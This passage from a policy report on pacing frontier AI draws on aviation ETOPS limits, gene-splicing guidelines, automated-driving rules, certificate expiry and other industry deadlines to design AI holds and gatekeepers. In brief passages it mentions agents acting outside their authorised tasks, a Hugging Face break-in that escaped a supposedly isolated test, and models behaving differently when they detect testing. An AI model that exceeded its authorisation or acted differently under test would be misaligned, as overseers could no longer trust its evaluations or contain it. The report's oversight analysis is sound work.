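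Such a board would be slower than three companies deciding among themselves. Much of the delay that Roberts and Ziosi heard about arose because participants could not attend consistently and new people kept reopening old questions. Fixed terms and paid seats would reduce that problem without closing the membership. The founders might still refuse, since they would be paying for a body that could overrule them. A government would then have to make these rules a condition of recognising the authority's standards.

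## Limits lifted as evidence arrived: twin-engine flight, gene splicing and automated driving

Even a well-designed board would have to decide what evidence justifies letting developers go further. Regulators of other technologies have faced the same decision, and have sometimes set a tight limit first and loosened it later. They did this with twin-engine airliners, genetic engineering and cars that drive themselves on motorways. In each case a public authority or a public funder controlled the next step, even when industry experts drafted the rules.

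### Sixty minutes from an airport

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but over an ocean the second engine could also stop before the plane reaches land. American regulators have restricted such flights since 1936, when an airline had to show that it had landing fields at 100-mile intervals along its route. In 1953 they set the limit at 60 minutes' flying time from an adequate airport, at the plane's speed on one engine. The same limit applied to three-engine planes until 1964. This history comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration's guide for airlines, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008).

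As jet engines became more reliable, airlines pressed to fly twin-engine planes farther from diversion airports. The FAA raised the limit to 75 minutes' flying time in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in June 1985 and 180 minutes in December 1988. These rules are called ETOPS, originally short for "extended twin-engine operations".

An airline needed two approvals to use the new limits, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). The first was for the combination of aircraft and engine, which normally had to have run for at least 250,000 engine-hours in service worldwide. (A twin adds two engine-hours for every hour it flies.) The FAA then looked at how often crews had to shut down an engine in flight. For 120 minutes, a rate of about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours was acceptable if the manufacturer listed repairs and procedures that would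 bring it down to 0.02. For 180 minutes, the rate had to be 0.02 already. The second approval was for the airline, which needed 12 months' experience with the combination before flying 120-minute routes, and another 12 months on those routes before flying 180-minute ones. The FAA could accept less time from an airline with equivalent experience.

The 60-minute limit lasted 32 years before the FAA doubled it for qualified airlines, and the step from 120 to 180 minutes took another three and a half. In 2000 the agency allowed 207 minutes, but only over the North Pacific and only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight. That same year it asked an advisory committee to write a permanent rule that could raise the limit further. A working group of more than 50 people from airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions, regulators and groups supporting the families of accident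 victims spent two years on the draft. The FAA published their text for comment almost unchanged in November 2003 and issued the final rule in January 2007. This is a useful precedent for having AI companies draft a pacing standard, because the people with the expertise wrote most of the text and still had to ask the FAA for each approval.

### Working the risk

A rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours means one shutdown in every 50,000 hours. Suppose one engine has stopped and the airport is three hours away. If the engines fail independently, the chance that the second stops on the way is 3 × 0.00002, or 6 in 100,000. At the earlier rate of 0.05, the chance during a two-hour diversion was 2 × 0.00005, or 10 in 100,000. The longer diversion was therefore safer, because the shutdown rate had fallen proportionally more than the flying time had grown.

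These sums slightly understate the chance that the surviving engine fails, because it has to work harder than usual. *AMC 20-6 rev. 2*, guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, assumes that the surviving engine fails at twice the overall rate. The table adds that assumption and a case from the 2007 rule, which requires a rate of 0.01 for approvals beyond 180 minutes. All the chances are per 100,000 diversions that begin with one engine out.

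| Longest diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Second engine fails, same rate | Second engine fails, doubled rate | Same rate, plus a shared cause in 1 of every 1,000 shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.05 | 10 | 20 | about 110 |
| 3 hours | 0.02 | 6 | 12 | about 106 |
| 5½ hours | 0.01 | 5.5 | 11 | about 106 |

To find the risk for a whole flight, the first failure has to come into the calculation as well. EASA gives a formula for this in its guidance on longer diversions:

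*p* = 2 × *C* × (*T* − *t*) × *M* × *t* / *T*

Here *p* is the chance per flight hour of losing both engines to independent causes, *T* is the planned length of the flight in hours and *t* is the length of the diversion. *C* is the shutdown rate in normal cruise, which EASA puts at half the overall rate, and *M* is the doubled rate for the engine left running. For an eight-hour flight with a three-hour diversion and an overall rate of 0.02 per 1,000, *p* is 1.5 in a billion. EASA's ceiling for approvals up to 180 minutes is 3 in a billion. To set it, EASA took the rate of fatal accidents from all causes, about 0.3 per million flying hours, and allotted a hundredth of it to this kind of failure. With an overall rate of 0.05 per 1,000 and a two-hour diversion, *p* would be 7.5 in a billion, well over the ceiling. That may be why the FAA wanted the list of repairs even for the shorter limit.

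These figures assume that the two engines fail independently. If one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine, the chance of a second failure during a three-hour diversion rises from 6 to about 106 in 100,000, or roughly 18 times the independent figure. The trade publication Defense Daily printed a multiple of 1,668 for the same assumption, but its numbers only work if one shutdown in ten has a shared cause. Even at 18 times, the shared cause accounts for nearly all of the risk, so making each engine twice as reliable would reduce the total only from 106 to 103, as the last column of the table suggests.

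Shared causes have stopped both engines on twin-engine aircraft. On 24 August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus lost both engines over the Atlantic at night and glided to a landing in the Azores. According to SKYbrary's *A332, en-route, North Atlantic Ocean, 2001*, a maintenance error before the flight had caused a fuel leak at the right engine, the crew did not carry out the leak procedure, and the fuel ran out. In 1983 another twin landed without power because ground staff had loaded too little fuel. No record of engine shutdowns, however long, would have predicted either event. EASA accepts that propulsion accidents come mainly from shared causes, human error and engines that break apart, and that independent double failures are a small part of the problem.

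Regulators responded by adding requirements that apply no matter how low the engine shutdown rate is. Airlines must follow special procedures when they service both engines, so that a mechanic doesn't make the same mistake on each. The 2007 rule also requires newly certified aircraft to warn the crew of low fuel while enough remains to complete a diversion.

### After the approval

After the FAA approves an aircraft type for ETOPS, it continues to track the engine shutdown rate over the latest 12 months across all aircraft of that type, including those that never fly ETOPS routes. If the rate rises above the target, the manufacturers must explain what they are doing about it, and the agency can order repairs or withdraw the approval.

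It treats individual airlines more leniently because a single shutdown can give a small fleet a high rate. An airline with 100 twins flying ten hours a day builds up 730,000 engine-hours in a year, so it can have seven shutdowns and stay below 0.01 per 1,000. An airline with ten such planes builds up only 73,000, so one shutdown puts its rate at 0.014 for a whole year. Airlines feared losing their approvals through bad luck, and the FAA promised never to revoke one solely because of a high rate. A high rate leads to an investigation, and the agency may then shorten the permitted diversion if it finds a common cause or a systemic fault in how the airline operates.

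The FAA has also lowered limits. In April 2018 it cut the maximum diversion time for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce engines from 330 to 140 minutes (AINonline, 2018). Rolls-Royce had warned that if one engine failed, running the other at high thrust for a long time might make it fail too before the plane could land. This is another way engine failures can stop being independent, since the first creates the conditions for the second. Rolls-Royce had the most to lose by giving the warning, and the FAA could respond by lowering the limit instead of grounding the planes.

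By the FAA's account, the regime worked very well. Before 1985 the agency thought a shutdown rate of 0.02 was about the best the industry could achieve, and the rate has since fallen to 0.01 or lower. Twin-engine ETOPS flights rose from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. The FAA credits design changes and aggressive maintenance that manufacturers undertook to keep the rate below the limit. The FAA was judging its own programme, and engines would probably have improved anyway. Still, manufacturers had a strong incentive to work on safety, because one with a lower shutdown rate could sell planes for routes that its rivals' planes couldn't fly.

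An aircraft with no service record can also qualify, through a process the FAA introduced for the Boeing 777. The manufacturer must show that the new design avoids the faults that caused trouble in earlier ones, and pass a set of tests. In the European version, engineers unbalance the engine's rotors so that it vibrates, run it through 3,000 simulated flights and three diversions of the maximum length, and then take it completely apart to look for damage. The manufacturer must keep reporting problems for at least the first 100,000 engine-hours in service.

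### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA from one organism and splice it into another, and some of them worried about what they might create. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

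In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was to give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other was to splice in DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. Nobody could enforce the moratorium, but it held until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with precautions matched to how dangerous each experiment seemed.

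The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned the idea into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good laboratory practice) to P4 (a sealed facility with airlocks). They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on weakened strains of *E. coli* that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments required more of both. The guidelines banned a few kinds of work, including the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment.

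NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only the lowest level of containment or were exempt. Unlike the FAA, NIH had no failure rate to track, because nobody could identify a single illness caused by recombinant DNA. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists also tested a feared outcome. In a high-containment laboratory, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. They published this in 1979, shortly after the first relaxation took effect, so the decision to loosen the rules depended a good deal on expert judgement.

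The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, and later those funded by other federal agencies that adopted them. Companies using their own money could ignore them, though many chose to comply. Bills in Congress to extend them to everyone failed. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance that also applied to private laboratories.

Even researchers bound by the guidelines sometimes broke them. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing rival groups to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and the public learned of it only months later. The breach did no known harm, but it happened at a leading university, in a race for a valuable result, under a system that relied on each institution to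 supervise its own staff.

### Automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake a car on a motorway without further input from the driver, who must be ready to take over when asked. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments vote, adopted it in June 2020. It took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). National authorities apply it by approving or rejecting each type of vehicle.

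The first version allowed these systems only at speeds up to 60 km/h, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) shows. The consultancy Plaut (2022) adds that the road had to be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In practice, this limited the systems to traffic jams on motorways. In June 2022 the forum raised the limit to 130 km/h, and the change took effect on 4 January 2023, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*. The 60 km/h limit had been in force for just under two years.

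The evidence for this step is the weakest of the three. The trade publication Driving Vision News described the amendment as building on experience in various countries. But Germany had proposed 130 km/h in September 2020, four months before the original regulation took effect, and GlobalAutoRegs records that experts from China, France, South Korea, the UK and several other countries were already rather supportive. Germany's regulator gave Mercedes-Benz the first approval under the regulation in December 2021, and the system went on sale in May 2022, a month before the vote on the amendment, so customers had hardly used it by then.

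The increase from 60 to 130 km/h was also large. A car at 130 km/h has about 4.7 times the kinetic energy and braking distance of the same car at 60. If the driver takes ten seconds to resume control, the car travels about 360 metres instead of 170. When the FAA raised its limit from 120 to 180 minutes, it multiplied the exposure by only 1.5 and required a lower failure rate in return.

The governments asked for better equipment instead of a failure rate. GlobalAutoRegs lists new rules for changing lanes, stopping safely and responding to emergency vehicles, along with requirements for collecting data. In May 2022, a British expert reported that questions about lane changes above 60 km/h were still open. Asking for equipment may have been reasonable, since each new system still has to pass its own tests before it can go on sale. Mercedes later won approval for 95 km/h, well below what the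 regulation permits. But because of this approach, the regulation is a precedent for raising a limit by adding requirements, and a poor one for waiting until experience justifies the increase. The data recorders will make it easier to base the next decision on evidence, if regulators use them.

### A failure rate for AI

The ETOPS method relied on counting engine shutdowns. These were ideal because they were clearly defined, frequent enough to measure and almost always harmless, so the FAA could estimate the risk of a disaster without waiting for one to happen. An AI equivalent might be the number of times an agent acts outside its authorised task per 1,000 hours of operation. Most such actions would do little damage, but a few would resemble the break-in at Hugging Face.

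A developer running 1,000 copies of a model could accumulate 250,000 hours in less than 11 days. If it saw no unauthorised actions in that time, and every hour counted as independent evidence, it could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 0.012 per 1,000 hours. But the hours are not independent. All the copies have the same weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), so an instruction that misleads one can mislead them all. Unlike an engine, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test. As with the fuel leak, a low rate of ordinary failures would reveal little about the failure that matters most.

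In *Repurposing the Wheel*, Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) drew lessons for AI from five other fields, including banking, workplace safety and medical devices. They recommended that risk assessments cover how AI systems depend on one another, and that professional organisations gather anonymised reports of AI risks from industry. Both would help here, and by sharing incidents, companies could at least find out which causes recur at several of them.

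A count must also remain valid when new models arrive. An airline needed two years to work up to 180 minutes, while an AI developer's releases can come only weeks apart. Narayanan and colleagues want government agencies to re-test systems as they change. Europe's aviation guidance gives new engines credit for an older engine's record, normally requiring 100,000 engine-hours for a new engine but 50,000 for one derived from an approved design, depending on how much the two have in common. Engineers can compare turbines and controls part by part, but nobody can yet compare two AI models in that way to determine how much of the first one's good record should count toward the second.

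### Limiting exposure while the evidence comes in

When regulators extended a plane's approval from 120 minutes to 180, the plane itself did not change. Only its exposure did, and the regulators had a formula for how risk grew with exposure. In AI, much of the change that pacing is meant to slow is in the model itself. Safe behaviour from a weaker model is some evidence about a stronger one, but there is no formula for applying that evidence to the stronger model, which may be able to do harm that the weaker one could not have attempted.

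The approach fits internal deployment better. A standard could limit how long an agent may work without a human checking it, much as the twin-engine rules limited flying time from an airport. Suppose a developer may let a model run AI experiments unsupervised for eight hours and wants to extend this to 40. If unauthorised actions occur at a steady rate, the chance of one grows in proportion to the length of the unsupervised stretch. To keep that chance the same, the standard could require the rate to fall to a fifth before allowing the extension. Since people would have to check the work more often in the meantime, the limit would also slow recursive self-improvement somewhat. It would not stop a single training run from producing a much more capable model, so a hold in that case would have to depend on a capability threshold.

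The limit has to contain the hazard as well. NIH could confine an experiment to a P4 laboratory and test for the feared outcome there. AI researchers can do something similar with dangerous capabilities, and they should, because biologists learned more from the mouse experiment than they could have from years of uneventful work in low-risk laboratories. But the Hugging Face attack began inside a security test that was supposed to be isolated. Researchers would need evidence that the containment works before relying on it to test a model.

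### Someone who can refuse

An airline had to show that it was ready before it got permission to fly further. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, are mostly free to train and use a more capable model unless someone shows that they should not.

The planned industry authority would not fill this gap on its own. In aviation, industry supplied the draft and the data, but the FAA could withhold approval from an airline that wanted it badly. An authority that depends on its members' consent would struggle to refuse one of its founders. NIH's power came from its money, so its 1976 guidelines missed private companies spending their own capital. The frontier AI developers are such companies, and a gatekeeper would need some other leverage to have NIH's hold over them, such as control of their computing power.

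An authority with the power to refuse may still lift a limit without good evidence. The governments behind Regulation 157 could have kept the limit at 60 km/h until they had a service record, but they raised it without one. A pacing standard would need to state in advance what record justifies the next step, so that an authority under pressure has to explain why it is accepting less.

Critics of pacing can also point to the harm done by refusing permission by default. Twin-engine planes spent three decades under a 60-minute limit, including years when engines were good enough for a longer one, and passengers paid for the detours. Supporters have a different reason to be cautious about these precedents. The feared disasters from gene splicing did not happen, and engines became more reliable, so regulators mostly had to decide how quickly to relax the limits. The Boeing 787 restriction is the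 main example here of a response to unfavorable evidence, and it only required the FAA to keep some planes closer to land for a while. An AI authority might have to tell a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that its best model had failed and that nobody knew how long the repair would take.

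## Dates set for a whole industry: web certificates, payment cards, mobile networks, Wi-Fi and chips

In aviation, gene splicing and automated driving, a public body controlled the next step, but other industries have set dates for themselves. Private groups have decided when to end long-lived web certificates, when to make shops pay for card fraud and when to freeze the text of a mobile standard. The planned AI authority would be in a similar position because it has no federal backing, so it would need to know why companies keep to a date they dislike.

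### Web certificates

When a browser opens a secure website, the site sends a certificate, a digital document used to verify its identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the web address. Every certificate expires, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the address has changed hands or that somebody has stolen the certificate's secret key.

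The shared rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers. A proposal needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers', and the issuers twice blocked proposals to shorten certificates' maximum life. In February 2017 they voted 24 to one against cutting it from about three years to about one, according to the security researcher Scott Helme. Google tried again in 2019, proposing to cut the limit from 825 days to 398. All seven browser makers voted in favour, but 20 of the 33 issuers voted against, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019).

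The issuers had reasonable objections. Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, explained that Entrust Datacard voted no because the browser makers had offered no comprehensive security analysis. He cited a poll by another issuer, DigiCert, in which 81 per cent of the customers who responded opposed the change and 70 per cent used no automation to replace certificates. Those customers run the websites and would have to do much of the extra work, but website owners as such have no vote in the Forum. Some issuers also stood to lose money. Critics quoted in TechBeacon's *Google, Apple, Mozilla enforce 1-year max certificate expiration* feared that shorter certificate lifetimes would drive customers to free services such as Let's Encrypt, which renews certificates automatically.

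Six months after the vote, Apple went ahead alone. *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (Wilson, 2020) announced that Apple's devices would require certificates issued on or after 1 September 2020 to last no more than 398 days. Few website owners could accept their sites failing on every new iPhone, so issuers had to comply whatever the other browser makers did. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, replied that she would have preferred the Forum to agree on the change but that "the ball is already rolling". Google then added code to Chrome that rejects certificates lasting longer than the limit.

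In July 2020 the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) wrote the browser makers' requirements into the Forum's own rules. Fifteen issuers voted for it and four against, and seven of the 15 had voted no the year before. By then an issuer that wanted every browser to trust it already had to meet the strictest version of each rule, but auditors did not normally check the browser makers' extra requirements. The standard therefore came after the enforcement, but it gave everyone a single text and let auditors check the limit.

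The next cut went through the Forum from the start. Apple proposed it, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed in April 2025 with 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining. All four browser makers that voted supported it. The dates are in the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*. The last column of the table shows how many certificates a website needs to stay covered for a year.

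| Date of issue | Maximum life | Certificates needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 1 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 2 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 4 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 8 |

Six of the issuers that voted yes had voted no in 2019. They may have been persuaded, or may have concluded that the browser makers would impose the limit anyway. They also had more notice. Apple had allowed six months in 2020, while the 2025 schedule gave issuers 11 months before the first step and almost four years before the last. DigiCert cut its maximum certificate lifetime to 199 days on 24 February 2026, almost three weeks before it had to.

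### How the browser makers enforce the limit

A browser can instantly check a certificate's dates and refuse the connection if the certificate lasts too long. The limit has some force even without such a check. Firefox apparently had none in 2020, but Wayne Thayer, who had worked for Mozilla, still saw value in a written policy. In the discussion that Wilson had started, he argued that public logs of certificates make violations easy to detect. Under Mozilla's policy, an issuer that breaks a rule must also file a public incident report. GoDaddy, which had voted for the July ballot, later issued a number of certificates that lasted too long. Sleevi, who worked for Mozilla's competitor Google, reported them in *GoDaddy* on Mozilla's public bug tracker.

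The final sanction is to stop trusting the issuer. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), no single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions to the Forum's rules, and an issuer that breaks them may lose its place in Chrome. Google can set a cut-off date, so that Chrome rejects certificates the issuer sells after it but accepts earlier ones until they expire. The issuer loses new business, but its existing customers' websites keep working. An AI gatekeeper could similarly refuse a developer's next model while leaving its current ones available. Developers would be more likely to believe this threat, because carrying it out would not cut off thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong.

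One weakness of the system is that the issuer itself writes the starting date into the certificate. In 2019 the CA/Browser Forum noted that past and present members had backdated certificates more than once to get around date-based rules. A developer that reports its own training dates could backdate them too, and AI has no equivalent of the public certificate logs.

The Forum's main argument for short certificate lifetimes is also useful for pacing. An issuer can revoke a bad certificate early, but revocation often fails because the issuer has to act in time and the news then has to reach the browser, whereas a certificate expires without anyone having to decide anything. In 2019 an issuer could rely on an 825-day-old check of who controlled an address to issue a certificate lasting another 825 days, so a mistake could survive for four and a half years. Once the 2025 schedule is complete,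 those two periods will be ten and 47 days, or 57 in total.

A pacing standard could also use expiry dates. Permission to use a frontier model for AI research might lapse after 90 days unless an assessor renewed it. If the assessor found a problem, or could not get enough access to look for one, the permission would lapse without anyone ordering a halt. This would give the developer a strong reason to help the assessor finish on time.

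### Payment cards

American payment cards long relied on a magnetic stripe that criminals could copy. A chip makes counterfeiting much harder because it generates a one-time code for each purchase, as Visa's *EMV Liability Shift* explains. But chips are useful only if banks put them in cards and shops buy terminals to read them, so each side had a reason to wait for the other.

Visa published its American plan for chip cards in 2011, and all four major card networks settled on October 2015 as the date from which whichever side had the weaker security would pay for fraudulent card use. A shop without a chip terminal, for example, would be liable if someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card there. Several merchant groups reportedly asked for more time, but Visa refused to move the date, according to FinTech Futures' *Visa Sticking to October EMV Liability Shift (May 4, 2015)* (2015). The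 networks never made the equipment compulsory. A company that missed the date would not be penalised but could be liable for fraud, according to EMV Connection's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* For cash machines, the shift came in October 2016 for Mastercard and October 2017 for the other networks.

Most shops missed the deadline. About 392,000 merchant locations accepted chip cards when the migration began, according to Visa figures reported by PYMNTS. That was roughly 8 per cent of storefronts, if the total was the same as in Visa's later counts. Visa (2016) reported a share of 36 per cent a year after the deadline, and ICBA (2018), an association of American community banks, reported 67 per cent by late 2018. A later count found about 75 per cent. Chip payments grew faster than the share of shops accepting them, since large shops handle more payments. Visa (2019) reported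 that its monthly chip volume rose from 4.8 billion dollars in September 2015 to 84 billion in June 2019.

Counterfeit fraud at shops that converted was 47 per cent lower in May 2016 than a year earlier, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Visa* (2016), and 82 per cent lower by the time of the ICBA report. Visa used the quarter before the deadline as its baseline for figures of this kind. Both percentages come from Visa, which had promoted the change, and cover only counterfeit cards used in person. Some criminals may have moved to shops without chip terminals or to the internet, where the chip offers no protection.

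Merchants paid for part of this. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, studied the payments that card networks took back from merchants after fraud. They concluded that merchants had borne a significantly higher share of fraud losses since the shift, but expected the increase to shrink if more merchants installed terminals.

A liability date lets each company decide whether to comply. Suppose a terminal costs 500 dollars. A café that loses 50 dollars a year to counterfeit cards may sensibly wait, while an electronics shop that loses 5,000 should buy one at once. The arrangement put most of the pressure, though imperfectly, on the businesses with most of the fraud. It worked because the losses were frequent, traceable and small enough for a shop to pay.

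A frontier model could cause losses that its developer cannot pay. For example, a company worth 500 billion dollars might plan a release with a 1 per cent chance of causing 10 trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 100 billion dollars, but the company's expected liability is only 5 billion because it can lose at most its own value. If a delay costing 20 billion removed the danger, it would prevent five times that much expected damage, but the company would still do better financially by releasing the model. Liability could support a pacing date for ordinary harms, such as agents that damage a customer's systems, but it would be much weaker for the disasters that most worry supporters of pacing.

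### Mobile networks

A mobile phone has to work with antennas, chips and networks from many companies. 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards organisations, publishes the specifications for this in numbered releases. It "freezes" a release on a set date, after which new features have to wait for a later one. This gives developers a stable text to build from while work on the next release continues, according to a 3GPP summary hosted by StandICT.eu.

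A freeze in this sense stops changes to a document. Companies can still build and sell products, and those involved usually want the freeze to come sooner. For example, 3GPP had planned to finish the first 5G specification in June 2018. In September 2016, one of its meetings endorsed a statement that the industry was strongly interested in completing part of it by December 2017 or March 2018, according to Qualcomm's *Acceleration of the 5G NR global standard gains industry momentum* (2016). That part let operators add 5G radio to their existing 4G networks, so they could start selling 5G before rebuilding the rest of the network.

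A group of companies announced their support for the faster schedule on 27 February 2017, and 3GPP agreed to it on 9 March, according to the UCSD Center for Wireless Communications' *3GPP Completes Initial 5G NR Specification*. Qualcomm (2017), which makes phone chips, lists AT&T, NTT DOCOMO, SK Telecom, Vodafone and Ericsson among its partners in this effort. 3GPP delivered the specification in December. Vodafone's head of research and development said this was six months earlier than expected (RF Globalnet, 2017).

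The speed delayed other work. Balazs Bertenyi, who chaired the 3GPP group responsible for radio, put early studies for the next release on hold so that his members could finish this one, according to Mobile World Live. The rest of the release came later. Work on full 5G networks continued through 2018, according to 3GPP's *Release 15* (2019). Bertenyi (2018) gives the dates for freezing the message formats as March 2018 for the part operators wanted first, September 2018 for full 5G networks, and June 2019, under a schedule adjusted the previous December, for some further ways of moving from 4G to 5G.

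3GPP doesn't need to punish companies that ignore its specifications, because an incompatible phone won't connect and operators won't buy equipment for a network that no phone can use. The episode is also a counterexample to the usual complaint that standards bodies are slow, since 3GPP cut six months from a schedule of less than two years when its largest members expected to make money from an earlier date. Members whose income depends on releasing AI models would not give that kind of support to a proposal to delay them.

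### Wi-Fi and chips

The history of 802.11n, a version of Wi-Fi, suggests that a company cannot slow a market simply by withholding the standard when customers want the product. While IEEE spent years on the text, manufacturers sold equipment based on drafts. In 2007 the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry association that certifies Wi-Fi products, began to certify equipment against one of those drafts. IEEE did not finish the standard until 2009. Buyers took some risk that their equipment would not match the final version, but certification let most of them ignore it.

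The standards body had no power to delay the products, and their certifier had little reason to try. An AI authority that took two years to agree on a safety test could be just as unable to delay releases, and an eager auditor might certify models against the draft test. A late standard delays a release only if a law, contract or gatekeeper forbids releasing without it.

The semiconductor industry published dates but had no way to enforce them. Until 2016, its associations produced a shared roadmap, at first only in the United States and later also in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The roadmap gave estimated dates for each new generation of chips and listed the problems that engineers had to solve by then. A chip factory depends on machines and materials from many suppliers, who needed to know years ahead what to have ready.

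The roadmap was a forecast, but companies treated it as a target to beat. A chipmaker planning to meet the published date had to assume a rival was aiming for an earlier one. In the late 1990s the industry got ahead of the roadmap, and later editions moved dates earlier.

A published speed limit for AI would restrain the fastest companies, but it could become a target for the others. Suppose a standard allowed the time horizon of a company's best model to double no faster than every eight months. A developer whose horizon was doubling every ten months would learn that its rivals planned to use the whole allowance, and might speed up to match them. A standard that requires particular safety evidence before the next step carries less of this risk, because it does not publish a rate that everyone expects to reach.

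### Why some dates hold

The cases differ in what the date was for and in what happened to a company that ignored it.

| Case | What the date did | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | Retired a product that issuers wanted to keep selling | Browsers reject the certificate |
| Payment cards | Sped up the purchase of new equipment | The company pays for counterfeit fraud |
| 3GPP releases | Helped rivals launch compatible products sooner | The product may not work with others |
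| 802.11n | Came after the products were already on sale | None, once draft certification began |
| Semiconductor roadmap | Encouraged companies to reach each generation sooner | Falling behind competitors |

None of these dates made a company hold back a better product that was ready to sell. Web certificates come closest, since the browser makers took a profitable product away from companies that had voted to keep it, but those companies could still sell certificates with shorter validity periods. Holding back a frontier model is a greater sacrifice, because the developer may have nothing comparable to sell in the meantime. Rivals who agree among themselves to hold back models also run a legal risk, since companies have been prosecuted over earlier agreements on dates.

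Browser makers could easily enforce the certificate limit because rejecting a certificate loses them no sales and makes their users safer. The card networks also benefited from less fraud, while shops and banks bought most of the equipment. By contrast, the FAA could restrict twin-engine flights because it had legal power and no ticket sales to lose.

The number of gatekeepers a company needs also matters. A website needs to work in every major browser, so the strictest browser maker sets the rule, which is why Apple could act alone. A company that needs only one of several suppliers can go to the most lenient. Suppose a developer faces four gatekeepers, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of enforcing a hold. If the developer needs all four, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. If it needs only one, it is stopped only when all four refuse, and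 the chance of that is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent.

### Who could refuse an AI developer

The main candidates are the companies that supply a developer's computing power and those that bring its models to users.

| Possible gatekeeper | What it could refuse | Stages it could reach | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Computing time | Training, internal deployment and release | Income from very large customers, and part of the value of any shares it owns in them |
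| Chip suppliers | New chips | Mainly future training | Sales, possibly to a rival supplier |
| App stores | A place in the store | General release | Commission on subscriptions |
| Large customers | Contracts for a new model | Limited and general release | Tools that their own competitors may still use |

Cloud providers have the widest reach. A developer that rents its computers cannot train a model or run it internally if the provider turns them off. But the developer could rent from another provider, so a provider acting alone would mostly lose a customer to its competitors. Some providers also own shares in the developers they supply. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A provider is more likely to cut off computing power for a model on hold if its contract already requires it to, and if the other large providers have signed the same terms. This would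 not affect developers that own their data centres.

Chip suppliers are fewer, which makes agreement easier, and Nvidia is by far the most important. But once a supplier has delivered its chips, it can't stop a developer from using them unless it has built in a way to switch them off, whereas a browser can reject a certificate each time somebody visits a website. The supplier could refuse the next order, which would slow a developer that was short of computing power, but this would be a poor way to enforce a two-week hold because the developer could carry on with the chips it had.

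App stores most resemble browsers. An AI company that sells to the public wants its app on both iPhones and Android phones, so either Apple or Google could cause it real trouble by refusing the app. Apple would lose some subscription income but depends less than Google on selling frontier models. However, people could still use the model through a website, and businesses could still connect their own software to it directly. A refusal would also come too late to affect training or internal deployment.

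Large customers, like developers, face pressure from competitors. A bank that refuses a new model may lose ground to a bank that buys it. Government agencies face less of this pressure, and a large government could set one rule for all its purchases. Customers could also refuse to buy from any developer that skipped a hold during training, even if the finished model passed its tests. They would need evidence of what the developer did before the model went on sale.

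Google's position is the most unusual because it rents out computing power, designs AI chips, runs an app store, develops frontier models and is helping to plan the industry authority. It could refuse a rival at almost every stage, so there is good reason for someone else to decide when it should.

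## Deciding what starts a hold and what ends it

A cloud provider or app store could refuse to serve a model on hold only if it knew when the hold began and what would end it. The proposals from AI companies leave most of this open. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an industry standard that sets a first limit on development and lists what companies must achieve before exceeding it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* pointed out that he set no limit or date. Amodei wants a qualified agency, such as CAISSI, to set capability thresholds, but he suggests no values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

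### Nine blanks to fill

A pacing clause that an assessor could apply has at least nine parts.

| Part | What the drafters must settle | What can happen if they leave it vague |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Which models count, including modified copies | A developer moves the work to a model outside the rule |
| Activity held | Training, internal use, release, or all of them | The company stops selling a model and keeps training it |
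| Trigger | The result or event that starts the hold | Each company picks the moment that suits it |
| Test method | Who runs the test, with what tools, and how they score it | Two honest testers disagree |
| Decision-maker | Who declares a hold, and by what deadline | Nobody does |
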